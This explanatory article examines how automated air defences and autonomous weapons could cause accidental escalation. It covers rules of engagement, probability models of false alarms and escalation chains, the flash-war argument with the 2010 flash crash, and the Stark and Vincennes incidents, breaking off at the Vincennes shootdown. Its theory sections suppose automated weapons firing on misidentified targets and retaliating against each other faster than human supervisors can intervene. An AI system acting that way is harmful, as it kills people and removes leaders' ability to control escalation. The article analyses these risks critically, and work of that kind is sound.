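# Accidental escalation from automated military responses, and the difficulty of writing rules of engagement for machines

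## What automated weapons, rules of engagement and accidental escalation are

Accidental escalation happens when a conflict grows because of an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a navigation error, a malfunction or a shot at the wrong aircraft. Automated air defences can cause such an event. Armed forces use them because missiles and aircraft can arrive faster than a crew can work through the data by hand, but a system that mistakes a harmless object for an attacker may fire on it just as quickly. Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from political and military authorities on when, where, against whom and how a force may fight. They exist partly to prevent such accidents, but people write them for other people to interpret, and they are hard to turn into limits that a machine can execute.

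### One engagement, step by step

A destroyer might be patrolling a narrow sea, close to a state with which its government is on bad terms but not at war, when its radar picks up an unknown aircraft 40 nautical miles away, closing at 480 knots. The aircraft would be overhead in five minutes. Military writers call what happens in those five minutes the detect-to-engage sequence, or the kill chain.

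An American destroyer detects targets with Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radars, computers and missiles. The radar searches automatically, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) says it can track more than 100 targets at once. Near a coast, according to FAS's *AN/SPY-1 Radar*, an undated technical summary, crews must set the radar to look above the terrain, or echoes from the land will show up as false targets. This setting may leave the ship more exposed to low, fast attackers.

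The next step is tracking, in which software merges successive detections from several sensors into a single track file (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). People do almost none of this work, and every later step relies on it.

An error in classification can make a harmless aircraft a target. The crew checks whether the aircraft is following a civil air route, whether it is climbing or descending, what its radar is emitting and whether the pilot answers the radio. They also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the ship sends a radio query and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an old code, and a neutral airliner doesn't carry the military code. Software can do part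 of the sorting. FAS lists identification "doctrine" among the functions of Aegis, meaning conditions the crew loads beforehand for labelling a track, such as its speed, its distance and whether it has answered.

Misidentification means assigning an object to the wrong class, an error that people make as well as machines. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentification. Human operators made most of those errors. CNAS takes this as a reason to expect better results from improved software, but a count of human errors does not show how a machine would have classified the same people.

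In Watermolen's account, operators then choose the weapon, while the Weapon Control System calculates the timing and intercept point. FAS notes that weapons doctrine can also trigger a semi-automatic or automatic response. In a semi-automatic response, the software prepares an engagement and waits for approval, whereas in an automatic one it proceeds once the track meets the stored conditions.

Firing is almost entirely automated, from launch through guidance. FAS adds that after the first salvo, the Aegis weapon control software blocks a second one against the same target until it has an assessment of whether the first succeeded. Engineers built in this restraint, so operators don't have to remember it under pressure.

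### Automated and autonomous, in the loop and on the loop

In ordinary engineering usage, an automated system follows rules written beforehand, while an autonomous one works out how to reach a goal in conditions its designers did not list. Weapons policy uses "autonomous" differently. In its directive on autonomy in weapons, the US Department of Defense applies the word to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this as the standard view and point out that it applies regardless of a weapon's inner workings. Landmines, missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar emissions and even purely mechanical devices can therefore qualify.

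They think the standard view is too broad for the wider debate, and they make the same criticism of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that a UN expert group agreed in 2026. But narrow definitions can also cause problems. Until recently, Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which made it easy to say that Britain had none. The broad definition is better for studying accidents, because the risk of a mistaken shot depends on whether a person checks the machine's classification before it fires, and a simple machine can lack that check as easily as a sophisticated one.

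A weapon of this kind carries a target profile, a stored description that it compares with what its sensors detect. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that because the surroundings partly trigger the weapon, the people who configure and launch it may not know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the attack. They decide beforehand, based on assumptions about what the weapon will encounter. CNAS distinguishes such weapons from semi-autonomous ones, for which a person selects the target or a specific group of targets before launch and the weapon only carries out the attack.

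The "loop" terms describe a person's role while the weapon is operating. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, through confusion or lack of time, the weapon fires only under the second arrangement. A missile detected 15 nautical miles away and approaching at 600 knots arrives in ninety seconds. Navies want the second arrangement available for this reason, but the short time also means a supervisor may have little chance to use the veto.

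A decision-support system identifies, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person. But an officer with ninety seconds and one screen may have only the recommendation to go on. The wider term "automated response" is therefore useful because it covers both actions a machine starts and actions a person approves mainly because a machine recommended them.

### Systems in service, and two reports from Ukraine

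Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, and Aegis both date from the 1980s. CNAS describes both as having automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. Crews can quickly return either system to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Warships also carry close-in guns as a last defence. The American Mk 15 Phalanx has its own radar, and in automatic mode it searches for targets, tracks them and opens fire by itself.

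Designers have usually kept autonomous weapons safe by restricting where they can fire and what they can fire at. CNAS gives the example of CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, so its location ruled out most unintended targets. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon meant to hunt missile launchers, lacked that protection. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles of ground for anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders there judged the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches.

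Newer drones are also becoming more automated. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, reported on interceptors that automate 95% of the work of bringing down Shahed attack drones. That percentage is not very informative unless we know which step makes up the remaining 5%.

Two other reports from 2026 describe drones that attacked or killed people with no communications link, so nobody could have called them back. The first appeared in *New Scientist* on 10 June and came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. According to his account, as relayed in OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026), a Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had launched ten drones two years earlier. They flew three to five kilometres towards the front and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for people,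 vehicles and buildings and attacked them. Piloted drones later checked the result, which Kokhanovskyy put at a few soldiers and one truck.

The evidence for this is thin. Kokhanovskyy was not present, no footage shows the attacks, and Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test. According to a Slovene report, *Potrjeno* (2026), the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had caused the deaths because the scene resembled those left by ordinary Ukrainian drones. But a piloted drone would fit the scene just as well. Accounts also differ on Kokhanovskyy's role. *Potrjeno* reports that he insists the drones were not his company's, while HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* describes him as the supplier of the technology. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) was right to add "if confirmed". Ukrainian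 officials say that their rules bar AI from making the final decision to attack.

The second report is supported by wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises the *New York Times* investigation, in which researchers found an Nvidia computing module and code listing the kinds of object the system had learned to recognise, but no remote-control antennas. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its own. Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία* adds that about five other drones flew with it and that none of them emitted radio signals. Most of these findings come from Ukrainian officers and specialists, who belong to one side in the war, but the evidence is physical and others could check it.

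The label "fully autonomous" remains doubtful. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses it, as did most coverage, but The Insider reports that operators had sent the drone to that station to pick out a propane tank by itself. CNAS defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it chooses within a group of targets that a person has already selected. The drone then failed to get around a building and exploded short of the tank, so it exploded where it did more because of poor flying than poor target recognition.

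### Rules of engagement

Political leaders and senior commanders set the rules that determine whether the destroyer's captain may fire on the approaching aircraft. In the United States, the President and the Secretary of Defense have the authority to approve them. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, issues a standing set that applies by default. For a particular operation, the regional commander can request supplementary permissions or impose extra restrictions, and the rules are then passed down the chain of command with the operation order. Commanders at each level may generally tighten the rules but need approval from above to loosen them. NATO uses a similar process of request and authorisation, but approval comes from the North Atlantic Council, where all the member governments must agree. Each government can still hold its own units to stricter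 limits.

Lawyers, policy officials and operations staff all contribute to rules of engagement. The rules cannot authorise anything that the law of armed conflict or the law of self-defence forbids. Policy usually adds further restrictions, so a captain can break the rules of engagement without breaking the law. For example, a government might prohibit pursuit across a border that its forces could lawfully cross, because it fears how the neighbour would respond. Operational needs sometimes justify looser rules, since a ship that must wait too long for permission cannot protect the convoy it is escorting.

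Mission rules are permissions that leaders can grant or withhold, but under the US standing rules a unit commander always has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit. Either a hostile act or hostile intent can trigger this right of self-defence. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which the commander has to infer from behaviour that is often ambiguous.

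If political leaders have declared an opposing force hostile, mission rules can let a crew attack its members because they belong to that force, without waiting for them to do anything threatening. The crew then needs positive identification, which is the degree of certainty the rules require that an object is a permitted target. American rules for Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one.

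The destroyer's country is at peace, so no such declaration exists and only self-defence could justify a shot. The captain has to judge what the pilot is about to do. Software in automatic mode would use speed, range, course and a missing IFF reply as substitutes for that judgement about intent.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

If the destroyer fires, the type of escalation depends on who intended what. The usual terms for these types come from RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Forrest Morgan and four colleagues wrote for the US Air Force. The study defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds therefore depend partly on perception, and the two sides may place them differently.

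It is deliberate escalation if the government orders the aircraft shot down knowing that the other state will see this as a step up, and judging that the action is worth the consequences. The government may want a direct military advantage or to signal worse to come. The remedy is deterrence, which means persuading the opponent beforehand that escalating will bring it too much harm or achieve too little.

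Now suppose the aircraft is an unmanned scout. The crew identifies it correctly and shoots it down, which their government regards as routine but the other state regards as an attack on its forces. RAND calls this inadvertent escalation. The crew did what they meant to do, but their side misjudged the other state's threshold for escalation. Deterrence can't prevent escalation that a state doesn't know it is choosing, so each side needs to learn the other's thresholds and make its own clear. States often hesitate to disclose their thresholds because doing so also reveals where they are weak.

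If the aircraft turns out to be an airliner, the escalation is accidental. RAND counts misidentification as a cause of accidental escalation, along with navigation errors and mechanical failures. It also includes acts that a unit commits on purpose but against its leaders' wishes, because it misunderstood or ignored its orders. The remedies are reliable equipment, training, firm command and suitable rules of engagement. RAND traces such accidents mostly to the front line. With automation, some originate earlier, with whoever wrote the target profile or loaded the doctrine before the ship sailed.

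RAND warns that these are ideal types and that real events mix them. A state that retaliates after a false report of an attack is escalating deliberately, but the cause looks much like an accident. Precautions can also conflict, since steps meant to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely. For example, a ship that keeps its defences in automatic mode to convince a rival that a surprise strike would fail also risks causing an accident.

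The study treats it as almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", though it concedes that faster weapons let a force cross thresholds sooner. The claim is harder to maintain for a defence system in automatic mode, because the last human act before it fires on an airliner may have been to switch it on, hours before the plane took off.

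## Theory of how one misidentification could widen into a war

An automated air defence system can classify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong most of the time when it reports an attacker, because real attackers are rare. Whether a false report leads to a war depends on how certain the identification must be before the crew or the software fires, and on how many further engagements each shot provokes.

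### Rare attackers and false alarms

Suppose a ship's radar follows 10,000 tracks over months of peacetime patrols, and exactly one of them is an attacker. The software flags 99% of attackers and only 0.1% of harmless aircraft. It will almost certainly flag the attacker, but it will also flag about ten of the 9,999 harmless aircraft. An alarm is then right about 9% of the time:

0.99 / (0.99 + 9.999) ≈ 0.09

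This figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of tracks that are hostile. If 100 of the 10,000 tracks were attackers, as might happen in a war, the same software would flag 99 of them and about ten harmless aircraft, so 91% of alarms would be correct. Engineers can use trials to measure the detection and false-alarm rates, but not the base rate in a future crisis.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. A sensor that flags 99% of attackers and 1% of harmless aircraft would raise the 9% to about 91%. But checks often fail together. For example, a missing IFF reply is almost no evidence that an airliner is hostile, however many times the ship repeats the query.

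Small error rates also add up. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites a Pentagon advisory panel's estimate that Patriot batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each observation carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one fatal error in a million observations would be 63%.

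### How sure to be before firing

A 9% chance of being under attack could still justify a shot if waiting is dangerous enough. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, C_wrong the cost of shooting down a harmless aircraft and C_missed the cost of letting an attacker through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, while holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Firing is better when (1 − p) × C_wrong is less than p × C_missed, which rearranges to:

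p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a wrong shot would kill 300 passengers and a missed attacker would kill 300 sailors, firing reduces expected deaths only when the aircraft is more than 50% likely to be attacking. If the captain regards losing the ship as ten times worse than shooting down a harmless aircraft, this threshold drops to 1/11, or 9.1%. After the peacetime alarm, the probability of an attack is 9.0%, just below the lower threshold.

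Suppose a wrong shot could also start a war, and count the loss of the harmless aircraft as 1, the loss of the ship as 10 and the war as 10,000. If a wrong shot has a 0.1% chance of starting the war, C_wrong rises from 1 to 11 and the threshold for firing rises from 9% to 52%. At a 1% chance, C_wrong is 101 and the threshold is 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small change in the estimated risk of war can outweigh everything the crew knows about the aircraft.

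A successful attack on the ship could also start a war. If that chance is also 1%, C_missed rises to 110 and the threshold falls to 48%, still far above the original 9%. When the two risks of war are equal and large, they outweigh the other costs and move the threshold towards 50%. It rises well above 50% only if a wrong shot is more likely to start a war than a missed attacker is. The formula also assumes that shooting down a real attacker has no cost and that the crew must decide now. They can often wait another thirty seconds for a better radar picture, though waiting becomes less useful as the aircraft gets closer.

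Captains and governments will weigh these costs differently, because the captain is responsible for the ship, while a war would fall mostly on people elsewhere. Rules of engagement let a government impose its own estimate of the cost, even in quite loose language. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre gave the example of telling troops that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. He thinks people can act on an instruction like that even if they're unsure what it means in practice, but doubts that AI systems would grasp the consequences in the same way. When software is in automatic mode, its stored conditions for firing imply a threshold, whether or not anyone calculated it. That threshold stays the same when the political situation changes, until somebody loads new conditions.

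### From one engagement to many

Suppose the destroyer fires on the wrong aircraft and each engagement provokes, on average, R further engagements. The original one provokes R, those provoke R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The expected total is two engagements at R = 0.5, ten at R = 0.9 and a hundred at R = 0.99, so a small increase in R matters far more when R is already close to 1. If R is above 1, the expected total in the model grows without limit, although real forces eventually run out of missiles or targets.

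Even with R above 1, a chain may die out by chance. If the number of responses to each engagement varies randomly around R (following a Poisson distribution), about two chains in three die out at R = 1.2, and about one in five at R = 2. A handful of contained incidents is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. Ten in a row would be better evidence, since that would happen only about 2% of the time at R = 1.2. But this holds only if the next incident involves a similar mixture of people and machines.

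In 2011, two booksellers' pricing software formed a loop with a growth factor above 1. According to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, one seller's software priced a textbook on fly genetics at 1.27059 times its competitor's price, and the competitor's software set its own price at 0.9983 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27. Starting from $100, the price would take 52 rounds to reach the $23.6 million eventually asked for the book. Neither rule looks absurd by itself, and either bookseller could have ended the spiral by changing one number.

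If two states, A and B, each answer every engagement by the other with 1.5 of their own, on average, each full exchange multiplies the number of engagements by 2.25. If A then introduces a review that cuts its average response to 0.5, the factor drops to 0.75 and the chain tends to die out, even if B changes nothing. The drawback is that A leaves some attacks unanswered.

R probably won't stay constant during a crisis. After an exchange of fire, each crew has good reason to think that more of the aircraft around it are hostile. In the example above, a change in the base rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 raised the chance that an alarm was correct from 9% to 91%. A crew that would have ignored an alarm before the exchange might reasonably fire in response to the same alarm afterward. If the first shot was a mistake, the crew's new estimate of the danger rests on that mistake. However,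 fear of a larger war could lower R by making both governments more cautious.

There may also be more than one initial mistake. Scharre notes that human errors tend to vary from person to person, but a software flaw is likely to exist in every copy of the system. If twenty ships make the same mistake at once, the expected number of engagements is twenty times larger. Even with a fairly safe R of 0.5, it rises from two to forty.

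Human review lowers R in proportion to the share of responses that reviewers cancel. If the automatic R is 1.5 and they cancel half, R drops to 0.75 and the expected total is four. If they cancel only a quarter, R is about 1.13 and the fighting still tends to grow. Reviewers who approve every recommendation leave R unchanged, and angry or frightened reviewers might order more responses than the software proposed.

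Delay gives people time to intervene, but it doesn't change R by itself. At R = 1.5, the twentieth round contains more than 3,000 engagements whether each round takes a second or a day. If each round takes a day, governments have twenty days to examine wreckage and telephone each other.

Nobody appears to have measured R for opposing automated weapons. Little data exists, since by Scharre's account armed forces have not widely used their air defences in automatic mode during conflicts. In finance, Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a model in which each price change temporarily raises the chance of further changes. They used it to estimate how many changes each one set off, in 10-, 20- and 30-minute windows on every day from 1998 to 2010. This "branching ratio", the market counterpart of R, rose over the period, and they found that growth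 in trading activity did not explain the rise. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review of such models, describes a continuing dispute over how to estimate the ratio. If researchers disagree even with years of rapid price data, a few dozen military incidents are unlikely to give a dependable estimate of R.

### The flash-war argument

The best-known argument that R could exceed 1 comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. It starts with the advantage a force gains by reacting faster, which may make its rivals feel that they must automate too, even if they distrust the results. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he cites Chinese military academics who have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions.

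Secrecy adds to the danger because an air force can test its own systems against each other but not against an enemy's real software. Opposing systems may meet for the first time in a crisis and respond to each other in ways that neither side's engineers expected. Engineers can't simply make their system predictable, since an opponent who can predict its behaviour can exploit it. If the systems' responses trigger one another faster than people can understand them, the result would be a "flash war".

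Defense One had already used that term in April 2015, with an example from computer networks. Country A breaks into country B's systems to steal information. B's automated defences trace the intrusion and attack the computers behind it, and A's defences respond in kind. When the number of attacks passes limits that the designers set in advance, each system extends its retaliation to new networks. Even operators who notice early face a dilemma, because whichever side stops first leaves itself open to attack.

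Later writers have mostly repeated the argument without adding evidence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) both cite the 2010 stock-market crash in support. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines drone fleets with "red lines" written into their software, where each violation triggers a response that crosses a deeper line on the other side, until the fighting kills almost everyone. This scenario assumes an R of at least 1 but doesn't explain why governments would set their red lines so that every permitted response crosses one of the opponent's.

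### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 10% within minutes and then quickly recovered. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities.

One firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then began selling them. Their selling increased the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. The high-frequency traders then passed contracts back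 and forth among themselves because there were too few other buyers.

The selling program used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but some of that volume was a reaction to its own sales. A warship's software could make a similar error. If the ship moved closer to a coast and the other side switched on more radars in response, software that counted active radars as a sign of hostile intent would classify that reaction as a growing threat.

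By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion. The regulators' report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), found that investors with longer-term reasons to trade had together sold more than 80,000 contracts net and bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The program ran both as the market fell and as it recovered, which suggests that the interaction between traders' systems mattered more than the program alone.

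Analysts still disagree about what caused the crash. The regulators' report found no manipulation, but in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market using automated orders. A senior CFTC official said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Scharre reads the independent research as pointing to a combination of causes, and says the analyses agree at least that automated trading made the fall worse. Manipulation is also a military risk, because an enemy or a third party could feed false signals to two automated forces and start them shooting at each other.

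### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The crash shows how a disturbance can spread, but the flash-war argument also needs a reason to expect one. For this, Scharre uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, seemingly unrelated parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Perrow argued that serious accidents in systems with both properties are rare but eventually inevitable.

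His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut down two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but a valve that someone had left closed blocked the water. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown the valve was closed. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam but then stuck open. Its indicator light also failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

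Several of the parts involved in the Three Mile Island accident were safety devices. Another safeguard can prevent a known failure, but it also creates more combinations for designers to check and more readings for operators to interpret. The operators had authority over the plant throughout, yet for over two hours they didn't know what was wrong with it. A supervisor with a veto over a weapon could be just as unsure what was happening and have far less time to find out.

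Scharre thinks Perrow's theory applies to weapons such as Patriot, and that the usual remedies of better testing, design and training can make accidents rarer but can't rule them out. This is plausible, but it is little help in judging how worried to be. Any event with a fixed chance each year becomes nearly certain over enough years, so "inevitable" could mean once a decade or once in ten thousand years. Scharre concedes that designers often can't predict the rate. The theory is more useful as a reason to build slack into the design, for example by having the weapon stop after each engagement and wait for a person before firing again. This limits wrong shots even when the person fails to prevent the first one.

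Scharre illustrates this with weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew has already chosen. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours while it searches for a radar to attack, but it destroys itself in a single attack. A reusable drone with the same seeker and several missiles could repeat an error until it ran out of ammunition. All three might be equally likely to misidentify any given radar, but the damage they could do before anyone could intervene is very different.

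### Who could call a halt

The crash ended soon after an exchange stopped trading for everyone at once. No one can do this in a war, as Scharre himself points out. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) likewise concludes that the lack of an overarching authority could make a runaway process worse in war than in finance. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, explains that a circuit breaker works because the exchange, not the individual traders, controls it. Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose that states agree by treaty to build a circuit breaker into their weapons, triggered by a shared measure of escalation.

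Pauses have limits even in markets. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee that reviewed the crash thought the five-second halt had worked well but might be too short if major news broke at the same time. Regulators later added more circuit breakers, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped. A pause in trading gives people time to find out that nothing fundamental has changed, but in a war something may have changed by then, because people may have been killed.

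This difference makes the analogy more alarming, since market losses can reverse within minutes and deaths can't. Other differences make it less alarming. Trading programs are built to trade with each other all day at very little cost per trade, whereas automated weapons spend most of their time not firing, and each shot uses up a missile from a limited stock. A state can also stop its own side without anyone else's permission. As in the two-state example, this can be enough to end the spiral if the government accepts the risk of stopping first.

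### Reasons a flash war may not happen

**Missiles take time to arrive.** Trading orders cross a market in milliseconds, but an anti-ship missile flying at 600 knots needs ten minutes to cover 100 nautical miles. If each side waits to see what the other's missiles hit before responding, there can be only about six rounds in an hour, however fast the computers are. A state that expects its forces to survive a first strike also has little reason to respond sooner than the incoming weapons require. This is a strong objection to the idea that a war could escalate in seconds, though it is weaker for cyberattacks, lasers and drones fighting at close range, which take almost no time to reach their targets. Even six rounds in an hour would be fast for governments that must gather ministers and check the facts.

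Faster decisions could matter even when missiles are no faster. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that faster decisions could speed up military operations overall, and that a government afraid of losing quickly might turn to nuclear weapons earlier. Frightened leaders could then escalate without any machine retaliating by itself. The paper also allows that automation could give leaders more time.

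**Defences mostly shoot at missiles.** Automatic modes on warships exist mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and shells. Destroying one kills nobody and gives the other side's defences nothing to shoot at, so two purely defensive systems that work correctly have an R close to zero. A chain can begin only if one of them mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as a Patriot battery did in 2003, or if one side also automates its attacks. Scharre warns that armed autonomous drones on patrol during a crisis could cause unintended escalation. Sending one out could amount to letting it decide whether to start hostilities. The objection therefore applies better to the systems that states have used for decades than to the ones they are now developing.

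**Leaders can decide not to retaliate.** A mistaken shot becomes a war only if someone orders the next step or has left that decision to a machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that many accounts of AI and nuclear danger assume behaviour that leaders usually avoid, because leaders want to keep control over escalation and militaries want weapons that work. An incident in 2019 gives this some support. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due.

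But governments have sometimes been willing to give up some control in advance. Most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system say that, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. *Strategic Stability* expects the temptation to give up control to be greatest for states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, so the caution of American leaders may not tell us much about how North Korean leaders would act. It also acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the argument about nuclear risk.

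Leaders can also escalate without machines. The Forge describes an exchange in February 2018 in which Israel shot down an Iranian drone, bombed the base that had launched it, lost an F-16 to Syrian missiles and then struck Syrian air defences, before Russia intervened to calm things down. People decided to retaliate each time. Human control gives leaders a chance to stop, and R depends on how often they take it.

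**Better sensors may mean fewer mistakes.** The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* expects that AI could reduce misidentification, and describes warning systems that pause an attack when they detect civilians. Faster recognition of a real launch would also give leaders more time to think. The Forge argues that the error rate is the wrong measure, and that what matters is how serious the errors are and how many go unnoticed because operators trust the machine. But the error rate matters too, since fewer errors mean fewer chances for a chain of escalation to start. How much is gained depends on how armed forces use the improvement. If new software cuts the false-alarm rate in the peacetime example from 0.1% to 0.01%, the ten false alarms become one, and an alarm is right about half the time. If that improvement leads the navy to have the software watch ten times as many aircraft,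 there will be ten false alarms again.

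## Investigations of air defences that fired on the wrong aircraft

US Navy crews in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes in 1987 and 1988. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark held its fire as an Iraqi fighter approached, and the fighter's two missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The inquiries into both cases are detailed enough to distinguish what the sensors recorded from what the crews believed.

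### USS Stark, the ship that held its fire

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. Before Stark began patrolling there, American staff officers told its crew that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a real danger. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry, and the US Navy (2018) released his report with the opinions blacked out. The rules of engagement he quotes already let a captain respond to an imminent threat, and they included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Crews were to ask an unidentified aircraft to identify itself, then warn it, then do something harder to ignore if it kept coming.

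On the evening of 17 May an American radar plane tracked an Iraqi Mirage flying south. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Stark received its first warning at 8 p.m., more than an hour before the missiles hit. At 8:15 the captain told the tactical action officer, who ran the combat centre in his absence, to watch the fighter closely. Just before 9 p.m. the captain went to his cabin. By 9:03 the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, and an operator asked permission to radio the standard warning. The tactical action officer, who expected the pilot to fly past, told him to wait. The crew were collecting data for the report they would have to file afterwards.

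At 9:05 the pilot turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles, already inside the nominal 38-mile range of his Exocet missiles. Nobody in the combat centre noticed the turn until about 9:07, when he launched the first missile. The crew sent their first radio warning a minute later, at about the time he launched the second. Both missiles hit at around 9:09.

The crew hadn't readied Stark's automated defences. The air-search radar's automatic tracker was out of order. The Phalanx gun stayed in standby throughout, and its operator had gone to the toilet at 8:50. When the tactical action officer finally sent someone to the weapons console, the ship's second-in-command was in the seat. Sharp concluded that the combat system, used properly, could have defended the ship before it took the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. That may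 slightly overstate what the Phalanx could have done, since it had been failing one of its tests intermittently and the crew hadn't fired it since March.

The Iraqi pilot was also mistaken. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he believed his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq considered any ship hostile. The Pentagon placed Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone, while Sharp put the distance at 20. Either way, the pilot was identifying the ship by its position on a chart. The United States responded by preparing a claim for damages against Iraq, so the attack did not set off a chain of retaliation.

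### The rules between the two incidents

After the attack on USS Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described them in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The revision clarified that captains could act once an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent. Their superiors stressed that captains didn't have to wait to be shot at and were unambiguously responsible for protecting their units. A notice to pilots in September 1987 warned that aircraft could be at risk if they ignored American calls or flew in a threatening way.

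Censors removed the text of the 1988 rules from the public version, so it is hard to tell how much the authority to fire changed. Stark's captain had already been free to act before his ship was hit. The rules may have changed mostly in emphasis, but that can still affect how readily a captain fires. Stark had failed to stop an attacker, 37 of its sailors had died and its captain had left the Navy, but nobody had yet faced consequences for firing too soon. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated the Vincennes shootdown, listed the Stark attack among the reasons the Vincennes' captain fired.

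### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat centre. Iran Air flight 655 left for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. Its normal route took it towards the ship, and Vincennes hit it with two missiles seven minutes after takeoff.

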